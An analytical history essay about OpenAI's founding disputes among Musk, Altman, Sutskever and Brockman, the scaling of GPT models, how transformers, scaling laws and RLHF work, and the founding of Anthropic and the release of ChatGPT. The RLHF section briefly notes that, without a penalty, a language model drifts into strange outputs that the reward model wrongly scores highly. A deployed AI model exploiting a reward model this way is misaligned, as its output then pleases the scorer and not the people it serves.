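Sutskever's recruitment was the most disputed point. Musk testified that he won Sutskever over while Google's founders tried to keep him, and that Larry Page never spoke to Musk again. Brockman testified that he had recruited Sutskever himself, and that Sutskever kept agreeing and then wavering until he said yes in a last-minute text message. On the morning of the launch, Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to phone anyone who was uncertain. At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word.

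This fits Brockman's story about the final step, but Musk's involvement may be why Sutskever was considering the job at all. Altman conceded in 2023 that Musk had been a "talent magnet" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*). He also called Musk a "critical contributor" on the witness stand (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman had good reason to play down Musk's role, so these concessions are stronger evidence than Musk's own claims.

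Musk was the main early donor. He also said that OpenAI got its computing power through him, because only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the phone. In September 2016 Microsoft offered three years of discounted compute on condition that OpenAI promote its products. Altman handled the terms. Musk objected angrily to the condition, and Microsoft dropped it. Musk's connections may well have started the talks, but Microsoft had its own reason to want a well-known AI lab as a customer.

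The trial did not settle which founders OpenAI had needed. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer announced an appeal. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury sidestepped the questions at the heart of the case. Even a ruling on the alleged promises would not have shown which founders were necessary.

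### The struggle for control in 2017

The founders fell out after they concluded AGI would take far more money than they had expected. In February 2016 Sutskever thought the field mainly lacked ideas, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 researchers had learned to use hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment, and he now attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and he wanted 5,000. He estimated Google Brain had about 100,000.

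All four founders came to favour a for-profit company that could attract investors. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step. During the next six weeks the founders negotiated over who would own and run the company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold more than half the shares. *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had at first asked for 90 percent. In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed to appoint four directors while the other three founders held three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he would have a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of about 16. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay,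 2026) reports that he repeated at the trial that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, his car company.

Altman did not believe that Musk would give up control. He recalled that when the founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, Musk said it might pass to his children. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to both men that Musk's plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the top job. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

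This reflects badly on both sides. Musk's email describes a plan to share power, but OpenAI says he offered no assurance that he would give up his majority. Brockman wrote in his journal that if they later created a for-profit without Musk, Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him.

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure" relative to Google. That night Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, advised Musk that he saw no way for OpenAI to raise money on Google's scale within a decade except by attaching itself to Tesla. Musk forwarded the advice to Sutskever and Brockman and said that Karpathy was right. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, according to a timeline of the dispute by OpenAI (2024), which is a defendant in it. Musk left the board in February. That December he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's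 chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." The others set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 that limited investors' returns.

If Musk had won, OpenAI would probably have become his company or a part of Tesla. It might have had more money sooner, since he was offering a budget of a billion dollars, but it might also have lost many of its researchers. Its research could also have taken a different direction. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better. That testimony calls for some caution because Brockman was a defendant with about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, but Musk's preference for robots and self-driving cars is well known.

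### Which founders the lab needed

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that the nonprofit had succeeded "because both you and Sam were in it". They were trying to keep both men and had reason to flatter them, but it is fair to say that the nonprofit needed both to succeed.

Without Altman, there would have been no proposal in May 2015. Musk was worried enough to act alone, having tried to buy DeepMind the year before, but he had not started a lab since, and after leaving OpenAI he took five years to found xAI. If he had started a lab alone, he would have controlled it from the beginning. Altman also mattered in 2017, when by their own account Sutskever and Brockman were ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI, while Altman "stood his ground".

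Without Musk, Altman would still have had Y Combinator, its wealthy contacts and a draft announcement that mentioned $100 million. Musk raised the figure to $1 billion so that OpenAI wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. That may have mattered a good deal, since Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because he thought Google was too far ahead. Without Musk, OpenAI would probably have been smaller and closer to Y Combinator, and would have had more trouble recruiting.

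The lab could have opened without Sutskever. At least seven other people had joined by launch day, including strong researchers such as Karpathy, John Schulman and Diederik Kingma. But it would have lacked its best-known scientist, and perhaps some of the people who came to work with him. Sutskever would most likely have continued his research at Google, where he had worked on machine translation. Google had far more chips than OpenAI, but also far more people sharing them. He estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work, and heavy use by Google Brain reduced DeepMind's quota.

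Brockman organised the offers, much of the recruiting and the daily work. Silicon Valley had other people who could run a startup, but few would have left a promising career for a nonprofit that expected to lose to Google.

Based on this evidence, the table gives rough guesses of the chance that a comparable lab would still have opened by the end of 2017 if one founder had dropped out of the project in early 2015. "Comparable" means independent of Google, aimed at AGI and able to spend tens of millions of dollars.

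| Founder removed | Chance of a comparable lab by the end of 2017 | Most likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | 45% | Musk in control |
| Musk | 55% | Smaller, closer to Y Combinator |
| Sutskever | 80% | Weaker research |
| Brockman | 85% | Slower start |

The four losses add up to 135 percentage points, so they are not shares of credit like Shapley values, which would total no more than 100. They also cover only OpenAI's start. The lab could still have closed in 2018, when its former co-chair thought it was doomed, and anyone considering a similar lab had the same reasons for pessimism. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever may have been harder to replace in 2018 than in 2015.

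### Hassabis's hope for a single project

Hassabis had hoped that the best AI scientists would work on one team as AGI came closer, so that nobody would have to cut corners to stay ahead. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, Mallaby calls this idea "crazy" in retrospect but says it seemed natural in 2010, when all the world's serious believers in AI could fit into one conference.

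According to Mallaby, DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who also backed OpenAI, heard DeepMind's plans there. When OpenAI was founded, Hassabis believed the two men had used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby writes that to people who believed in a single AI project, the founding was like the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden.

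The founding certainly damaged trust, but OpenAI had little need for inside information. Altman's case for starting it rested on Google's lead, which was public knowledge. The single project was also already in trouble, because Google owned DeepMind and anyone who joined would have had to trust Google with the result. Altman's own plan was also a Manhattan Project. Both camps liked the idea of uniting the best researchers, provided someone they trusted was in charge.

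### Did the founding start a race?

Companies were competing in AI well before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Google, Facebook and Baidu, the Chinese search company, were all hiring neural network researchers, and Baidu had recruited Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, in 2014. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, about 30 times as many as OpenAI. These companies wanted better products and the best staff. Until OpenAI was founded, DeepMind was the only well-funded lab openly trying to build AGI.

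DeepMind responded at once, but mostly by competing for people. Altman heard on the day of the launch that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for everyone at OpenAI. Brockman later alleged that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, to draw attention away from OpenAI. There is less evidence that DeepMind rushed its research. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, Hassabis turned to protein folding, a strange choice for someone who feared losing a race to AGI. Mallaby thinks that individuals like Hassabis had real freedom to choose their projects until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that competition took over afterwards. Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed Mallaby, also dates the end of the hope that a single lab would develop AGI to ChatGPT's release.

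OpenAI also helped its rivals by publishing its methods. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Karpathy warned Musk that a lab too poor to compete could make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale.

OpenAI's founding created a competitor, but the AI race began seven years later and depended on what OpenAI did in between. If OpenAI had collapsed in 2018, as Musk expected, few people would now blame it for starting a race.

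Someone else might still have started a race. Facebook had the money and the chips, but Mark Zuckerberg was dismissive of superhuman AI and would have had to change his mind. Baidu's strengths were in speech and search. The Chinese government announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, which would have pressured American companies even without OpenAI.

Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, and his book includes the argument that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition within the United States. One reviewer objects that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China have cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation. The reviewer also points out that in much of Mallaby's own evidence, Musk and Altman trigger the race for reasons unrelated to China.

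The published emails support the second point. Altman names only Google in his proposal, and China first comes up more than two years later, when Musk forwards a news article and calls it "maybe another reason to change course". The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. Governments can restrain a race when they try, but in 2015 no government was trying to restrain one in AI, and that would have been just as true without OpenAI.

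Without OpenAI, DeepMind would probably have remained the only large lab aiming at AGI for another two to five years. Google would have kept Sutskever and perhaps hired several of his colleagues, giving it a longer lead and less reason to hurry. Musk is the person most likely to have ended that lead. When he left OpenAI, he said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

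## The scaling of language models, 2017 to 2021

OpenAI's later influence came mostly from its GPT language models, each far larger than the one before. OpenAI announced GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. All three used the transformer, a design from Google, which had more money, chips and researchers than OpenAI. How much OpenAI mattered therefore depends on why Google didn't build GPT-3 first, and on how soon Google or anyone else would have built it without OpenAI.

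### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. It then relates the tokens to one another. In "The nurse sat down because she was tired", the network has to connect "she" to "nurse" to interpret the pronoun well.

It makes these connections with a calculation called attention. From each token's numbers it computes three more lists: a query (roughly, the information the token needs), a key (the information it offers) and a value (what it passes on). To update "she", the network compares the query of "she" with the key of each token so far, which gives each token a score *s*. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

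weight of token *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / sum of e^(*s*) over all the tokens compared

Suppose "nurse" scores 2, "sat" and "down" score 0, and no other words matter. Then "nurse" gets a weight of 7.4/9.4, or 79 percent, and the other two get about 11 percent each. The network mixes the three values in those proportions and adds the result to the numbers for "she". An ordinary layer of neurons then processes each token separately. GPT-3 repeats this procedure 96 times, then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

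Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the error, or loss, is:

loss = −ln(*p*), averaged over all the tokens

A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10 percent gives 2.30. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label the training examples, and their supply is as large as the supply of text.

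Most earlier language programs were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they train slowly because each summary depends on the previous one, so extra processors help little with a long text. A transformer works on all the tokens at once during training. It compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work, but on GPUs the gain from working in parallel was worth the extra computation.

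Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence. The resulting model, the transformer, beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German after much less training. The paper presented it as a better way to translate, and also tested it on parsing sentences.

### What a scaling law says

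A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers at OpenAI with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are essentially the network's weights. When the models had plenty of text to learn from, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* like this:

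*L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A 5 percent improvement is small, but every further doubling brings another. For a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. For one the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion, it gives 1.60. In terms of probability, the larger model typically gives the right token about 20 percent instead of 10. (GPT-3's real loss was somewhat higher, because the formula assumes more training than GPT-3 had.)

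Similar formulas hold for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Details such as the number of layers made little difference as long as the total size stayed the same. A lab could use these formulas to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

The line can't stay straight forever, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss can't fall, and treats the law as a local rule whose slope may differ from one range to another. In early 2020, going from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion meant trusting the line to hold more than a hundred times beyond the data.

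The formulas also don't predict what a model will be able to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, GPT-2 had answered 4 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 30 percent when given some examples. Readers had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones, but it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another.

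### How far ahead GPT-3 was

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The table gives compute in units of 10^21 operations.

| Published | Model | Maker | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10^21 operations) |
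|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | a few |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 | 8 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | 33 |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 | 110 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | 16 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 314 |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 | 50 |
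| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | not published |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 320 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 860 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 550 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | 2,500 |

Brown and colleagues calculated the training compute for BERT, T5 and GPT-3, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it for Gopher and PaLM. Google published the figure for Meena. Most of the other figures are estimates based on each model's size and the amount of text it trained on. The table leaves out sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their parameter counts make them look much bigger than they are.

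GPT-3 was ten times larger than Turing-NLG, which had held the size record for only three months. The record had grown about elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that rate, another tenfold increase would have taken almost a year, until around the end of January 2021, so GPT-3 came about eight months ahead of the trend.

Model size exaggerates the lead, though. In 2022 DeepMind showed that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Its Chinchilla model did better than Gopher with about the same compute, using a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text.

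Compute is a fairer measure of how early GPT-3 was. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 5.6 months after 2010. GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much compute as T5. At the estimated rate, that increase would have taken 18 months, but GPT-3 came seven months after T5, so by this comparison it was eleven months early. Compared with Meena, a Google chatbot that used about a third of GPT-3's compute, it was only four months early.

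Both trends include work that OpenAI had influenced. Nvidia and Microsoft modelled Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG on GPT-2, so the trend might have been slower without OpenAI. GPT-3 was some four to eleven months ahead of a field that OpenAI had already influenced.

### Copiers and companies already on the way

Another measure of the lead is how long others took to catch up. PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA, deliberate Chinese and Korean counterparts to GPT-3, passed it in size after about a year. But Huawei trained the largest PanGu-α on so little text that it used only a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3 in size and compute after 15 months, and its makers had followed GPT-3's recipe closely. These three models are weak evidence of what would have happened without GPT-3, because their makers already knew that GPT-3 worked.

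Microsoft and Nvidia are better evidence. They had built the largest models before GPT-3 and kept going afterwards. From Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, the size of their largest model doubled in five months. At that pace, they would have reached 175 billion parameters in June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, but this one uses nothing that happened after GPT-3. They actually had a model three times that size by October 2021, probably because they had GPT-3's example to follow.

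Google was also scaling up its language models. It followed Meena with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter chatbot model announced in May 2021, and then with PaLM.

DeepMind is the hardest company to classify. Gopher came out 18 months after GPT-3, but DeepMind had trained it in November and December 2020 and then kept it private for a year. DeepMind therefore had a larger model about seven months after GPT-3 appeared. Collecting the text and writing the software would have taken much of that time, so some of the work may have begun before GPT-3 appeared. But Brown and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving for early discussions of scaling at OpenAI, and Irving later moved to DeepMind and became one of Gopher's senior authors, so even DeepMind, the fastest follower, had learned something directly from OpenAI.

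### Baidu's scaling study and OpenAI's

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported scaling laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), more than two years before OpenAI did. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, using about 50 years of GPU time in all, and found that the error fell as a power law in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't make the power law steeper.

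For recurrent networks that predicted the next word, the exponent was 0.066, so ten times as much text lowered the loss by 14 percent. The corresponding figure from Kaplan and colleagues is 20 percent, though the two groups used different text and methods. Baidu therefore knew by the end of 2017 that language models improve predictably with scale, even without a transformer.

The two groups drew different conclusions from similar curves. Hestness and colleagues took the small exponent as a sign that language models would need far more data to improve much. They recommended scaling as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, and as a guide for people who buy or build computers. Their GPUs also ran out of memory when they tried to train the largest models on the most data. Splitting a model across several GPUs would have helped but required a lot of new software.

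Kaplan and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute. They recommended training a very large model and stopping long before it had learned all it could. The Chinchilla paper later showed that this underrated the value of more text, but their advice gave OpenAI a definite plan, and GPT-3 followed four months after their paper.

Other researchers had come close to OpenAI's formula in the meantime. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* set out to predict a network's error from both its size and the amount of training data. It noted that the Baidu study offered no way to do this for a given model. If OpenAI had never studied scaling, someone else would probably have published a similar formula within a year.

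Baidu didn't act on its finding, but several of its researchers did at other companies. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went to Google and worked on T5, and Narang was later a lead author on the PaLM paper. Mostofa Patwary went to Nvidia and worked on Megatron-LM. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, had also worked at Baidu. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper, with Amodei as first author, in which errors fell along a power law as the training data grew. So the idea spread from one lab to at least three companies that built large language models, which makes it harder to treat any of them as its only source.

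### The case that conviction was scarce

Many people knew about scaling, but someone still had to bet on it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals had the hardware, budgets and people to build GPT-3 but didn't believe it would be worth much. In Gwern's account, Google Brain was too focused on products, while DeepMind thought AGI would need many separate parts, modelled on those of the brain, and that researchers would have to invent each one before scaling it up. Sutskever and Amodei thought a simple network might become intelligent just by being made larger.

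DeepMind's own spending supports this argument. GPT-3 needed only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had announced in 2017. DeepMind could therefore have trained something approaching GPT-3 years earlier if it had wanted to spend the money on text instead of a board game. (It would have had to write the software first.)

Meena shows something similar about Google, which seems to have been held back less by a shortage of chips than by not knowing how best to use them. Four months before GPT-3, Google used a third as much compute as GPT-3 took to train a small model that went over the same text more than 160 times. By OpenAI's formulas, training a much larger model would have been a far better use of that compute.

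The bet on scaling was also less obvious than it looks now. Even Gwern, who was unusually sympathetic to scaling, had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, because models such as T5 and Turing-NLG seemed to be improving less than they should. In the 152 days after GPT-3, nobody announced a dense model even as large as Turing-NLG.

In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how much depended on Amodei, who insisted on scaling fast when colleagues suggested a more gradual approach. Hao also argues that Chinese companies would not have started rapid scaling on their own. At Google, the head of AI research, Jeff Dean, failed to persuade executives to invest much more in language models even after GPT-3, and they changed course only after ChatGPT.

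Belief in scaling also attracted investment. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's computers. Without GPT-2, OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3.

Sutskever has said that the ideas, data and compute for large neural networks were not enough, and that "conviction" was missing. He was one of the people who had it, so the explanation is flattering to him. He seems to have been describing the years around AlexNet, but the explanation also fits 2019 quite well.

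### The case that it was not

Language models were growing before OpenAI took them up. Brown and colleagues mention two Google language models, a recurrent one from 2016 with over a billion parameters and a sparse one from 2017 with 100 billion. Nvidia built Megatron-LM largely to show what its chips could do, and Microsoft used Turing-NLG to demonstrate new training software. Neither company needed a theory of intelligence to justify building bigger models, because bigger models gave better results.

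GPT-3 was also cheap for a company of that size. Training it cost an estimated $5 million or so, which Gwern compares to the annual cost of a handful of machine learning researchers. A firm can spend that much on a better search engine or translation service without believing it is on the way to AGI. People who expect a model to be slightly useful and people who expect it to transform the world would both approve the expense, and would start to disagree only when the price reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

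The cost of training was also falling. If better chips alone halved it every two years, the same training would have cost $2.5 million in 2022 and about $1.25 million in 2024. Researchers were also finding better training methods, which lowered the cost further. People need less conviction to try a cheaper experiment, as AlexNet had shown.

The lack of rival announcements in the months after GPT-3 is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time that other companies had little interest in scaling. A company that read the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and approved a project in June could hardly have announced a trained model by October. DeepMind began training Gopher in November. Google's executives may have been reluctant to put money into products, but its researchers trained LaMDA and PaLM.

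By 2021, the belief that larger language models would keep improving was no longer rare among people who followed the subject. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, notes that several participants expected the gains to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. In May 2022, Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, described a complete change of mood. Several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, and Google Brain and DeepMind were both giving priority to scaling. Gwern also conceded that delays caused by individuals can be made up later if hardware keeps improving. According to this "hardware overhang" argument, unused computing power accumulates while nobody tries to scale, so whoever eventually tries can catch up quickly.

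But the sceptics' quick conversion can support either side. They were easy to persuade, which suggests that a smaller success would have been enough, yet they still needed persuading, and GPT-3 persuaded them. The physicists who worked out how to build an atomic bomb couldn't be certain that it was possible, but everyone who came after them could. Norbert Wiener, whom Gwern quotes, thought that the bomb's feasibility was the most important secret the Americans gave away.

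Conviction about scaling explains well why OpenAI had GPT-3 in May 2020 and Google didn't. But it is a poor reason to think that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would all have stayed below GPT-3's level until 2025, since each was already building larger models and the cost kept falling.

### The people behind the models

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, lists its eight authors as equal contributors, so no one of them can be credited with its whole effect. Other groups were also looking for ways to process a whole text at once. A month earlier, Facebook's researchers had published a translation system that used convolutional networks for this purpose. Gwern thinks that even recurrent networks would probably have worked at GPT-3's scale, though training them would have been much more expensive and the engineering much harder. Without the transformer,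 something nearly as good would probably have appeared within one or two years. That would still have been before GPT-3 was trained, so the final delay could have been less than a year.

Alec Radford led the work on GPT-1 and GPT-2. Google researchers had already tried training a recurrent network on plain text and then adapting it to a task in 2015, and other groups published successful versions of this method a few months before GPT-1. Radford's choice to keep predicting the next word was more unusual. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, and after October 2018 much of the field followed it because such models scored better once adapted to a particular test. Brown and colleagues credit Radford with first showing that language models can learn a task from a few examples. Researchers who always retrained their models for each test had little reason to look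 for this ability. Without Radford, somebody building a large chatbot would have found it eventually, and Google was building one by 2020, so a delay of about a year seems a reasonable guess.

Jared Kaplan, a physicist, led the scaling study with Sam McCandlish. They first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and they helped choose GPT-3's size. The discovery largely didn't depend on them, since Baidu had already found the main pattern and others were close to finding the rest. Their work probably mattered more as an argument inside OpenAI, where it turned a hunch into a forecast that people could check against smaller models. Without it, OpenAI might have gone from 1.5 billion parameters to 15 billion before building a model of GPT-3's size, which would have delayed it by perhaps six months.

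**Dario Amodei** guided the scaling study, and designed and led the research on GPT-3. Of the people involved, he is the one whose absence would most likely have delayed GPT-3, because the jump in size was his decision more than anyone's and colleagues had argued for smaller steps. His group believed that another company would soon build such models, and hoped that being ahead would give them time to make the models safe. If they were right, his insistence gained OpenAI a lead but brought the technology forward by only some months; otherwise, he sped it up by much more than he intended. Progress at other labs suggests that he brought it forward by about a year, so his group was probably closer to being right, though a year is not trivial.

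Brown and colleagues call Ilya Sutskever an early advocate of scaling large generative models. He had the standing to make an unfashionable idea respectable within OpenAI, and he advised several of the people who built GPT-3. But he was not convinced of the value of large experiments until about 2017, and by 2019 Amodei, Kaplan and Radford could have continued the work without him. His influence on OpenAI's direction between 2017 and 2018 would have been harder to replace, though it is also harder to measure.

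These contributions depended on one another. Amodei's insistence would have achieved little without Radford's models, and Kaplan's forecast would have had no effect if nobody had wanted to act on it. Engineers such as Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Nick Ryder also did much of the work, making it possible to train one model on thousands of chips.

### How much later without OpenAI

If OpenAI had cancelled GPT-3 at the start of 2020, a model of the same ability would probably have arrived six to fifteen months later than GPT-3 did. GPT-2 and the scaling study were already public, Google already had the compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia were on course for a model of that size around June 2021. The six-month estimate assumes that someone at Google or DeepMind would have taken the scaling study seriously at once.

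If OpenAI had closed in early 2018, before GPT-1, the delay would have been longer. Nvidia and Microsoft would have had no GPT-2 to scale up, and most researchers might have spent another year or two on models like BERT. But Google would gladly have hired Radford, Amodei and Sutskever, who could have argued for larger language models there with access to far more chips, though to more sceptical managers. The delay would probably have been between one and three years, with 18 months as the best single guess.

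## Anthropic, ChatGPT and the race between labs, 2021 to 2023

Within a year of publishing GPT-3, several of the people who built it left OpenAI and started a rival, Anthropic, to make AI safer. Its seven founders were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Some accounts add Benjamin Mann, another of GPT-3's engineers. Less than two years later, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT, reportedly in part because its executives had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot.

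### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei had pushed for GPT-3 because he believed that the leading lab could take time to make its models safe before releasing them. This depended on the lab being willing to wait, but OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who draws on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, writes that Amodei had not intended this and apparently felt that Altman had misled him. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had done so over the company's deal with Microsoft or because it opposed selling AI. He said the group had its own vision of how to do these things carefully.

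Anthropic's founders justified starting a new lab by arguing that powerful AI was coming anyway, so careful people should be among those building it. They also argued that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, because some problems don't appear in weaker ones. Finally, they argued that a lab selling safe, reliable products could pressure its competitors to match it, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

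Many supporters thought Anthropic would keep up with the most capable models but not push beyond them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed this was an explicit policy. When a safety researcher later asked Anthropic employees about it, some replied that it had never been a commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities in its first years.

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but didn't release it. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised this decision because waiting until another company had a similar product avoided adding to the hype. By April 2023 Anthropic's priorities had changed. TechCrunch reported on a presentation in which the company told investors that it planned a model needing about 10^25 operations to train, some thirty times as many as GPT-3.

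### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3 was hard to use because it only continued text. Given a question, it might answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the answers people want. As *Compendium of problems with RLHF* explains, this kind of training needs a reward, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer by hand.

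OpenAI's version began with people writing sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. People then compared pairs of the model's own answers to the same request. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score *r*, such that:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model expects people to choose A 73 percent of the time. When people choose B more often than that, training moves the two scores closer together. Once the scores are good enough, the computer no longer needs a person to judge each answer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to increase, on average:

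*r* − *β* × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The second term penalizes drifting away from the original model. With *β* at 0.1, making an answer ten times as probable lowers its score by 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23 points. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce strange texts that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

The method made language models much more useful. In tests OpenAI published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

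Safety researchers developed RLHF. Paul Christiano led the first project at OpenAI in 2017, and Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human judgements instead of simulated ones. An attempt to apply the method to language models that year, with Alec Radford's help, didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano wanted a basic method in place so that researchers could study its failures and work on harder problems, such as how people can judge an AI's work when they can't check it themselves.

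### The release of ChatGPT

In autumn 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early the next year, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks instead, using an improved version of GPT-3. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that some executives worried that rivals would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. They also wanted feedback from users. Hao reports that the rival they had in mind was Anthropic, which was rumoured to be testing a chatbot. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

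Other accounts give competition a smaller role. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article saying that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, and revived it when those failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". OODA Loop reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled the executives spending a whole meeting debating whether to release it, with Altman in favour of "just trying it". These accounts can all be true, because the rumour may have determined when OpenAI released a chatbot it was already considering releasing.

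Even if the rumour about Anthropic was the only reason for the hurry, it brought OpenAI's public chatbot forward by only about three and a half months, because the original plan was to release the chatbot with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

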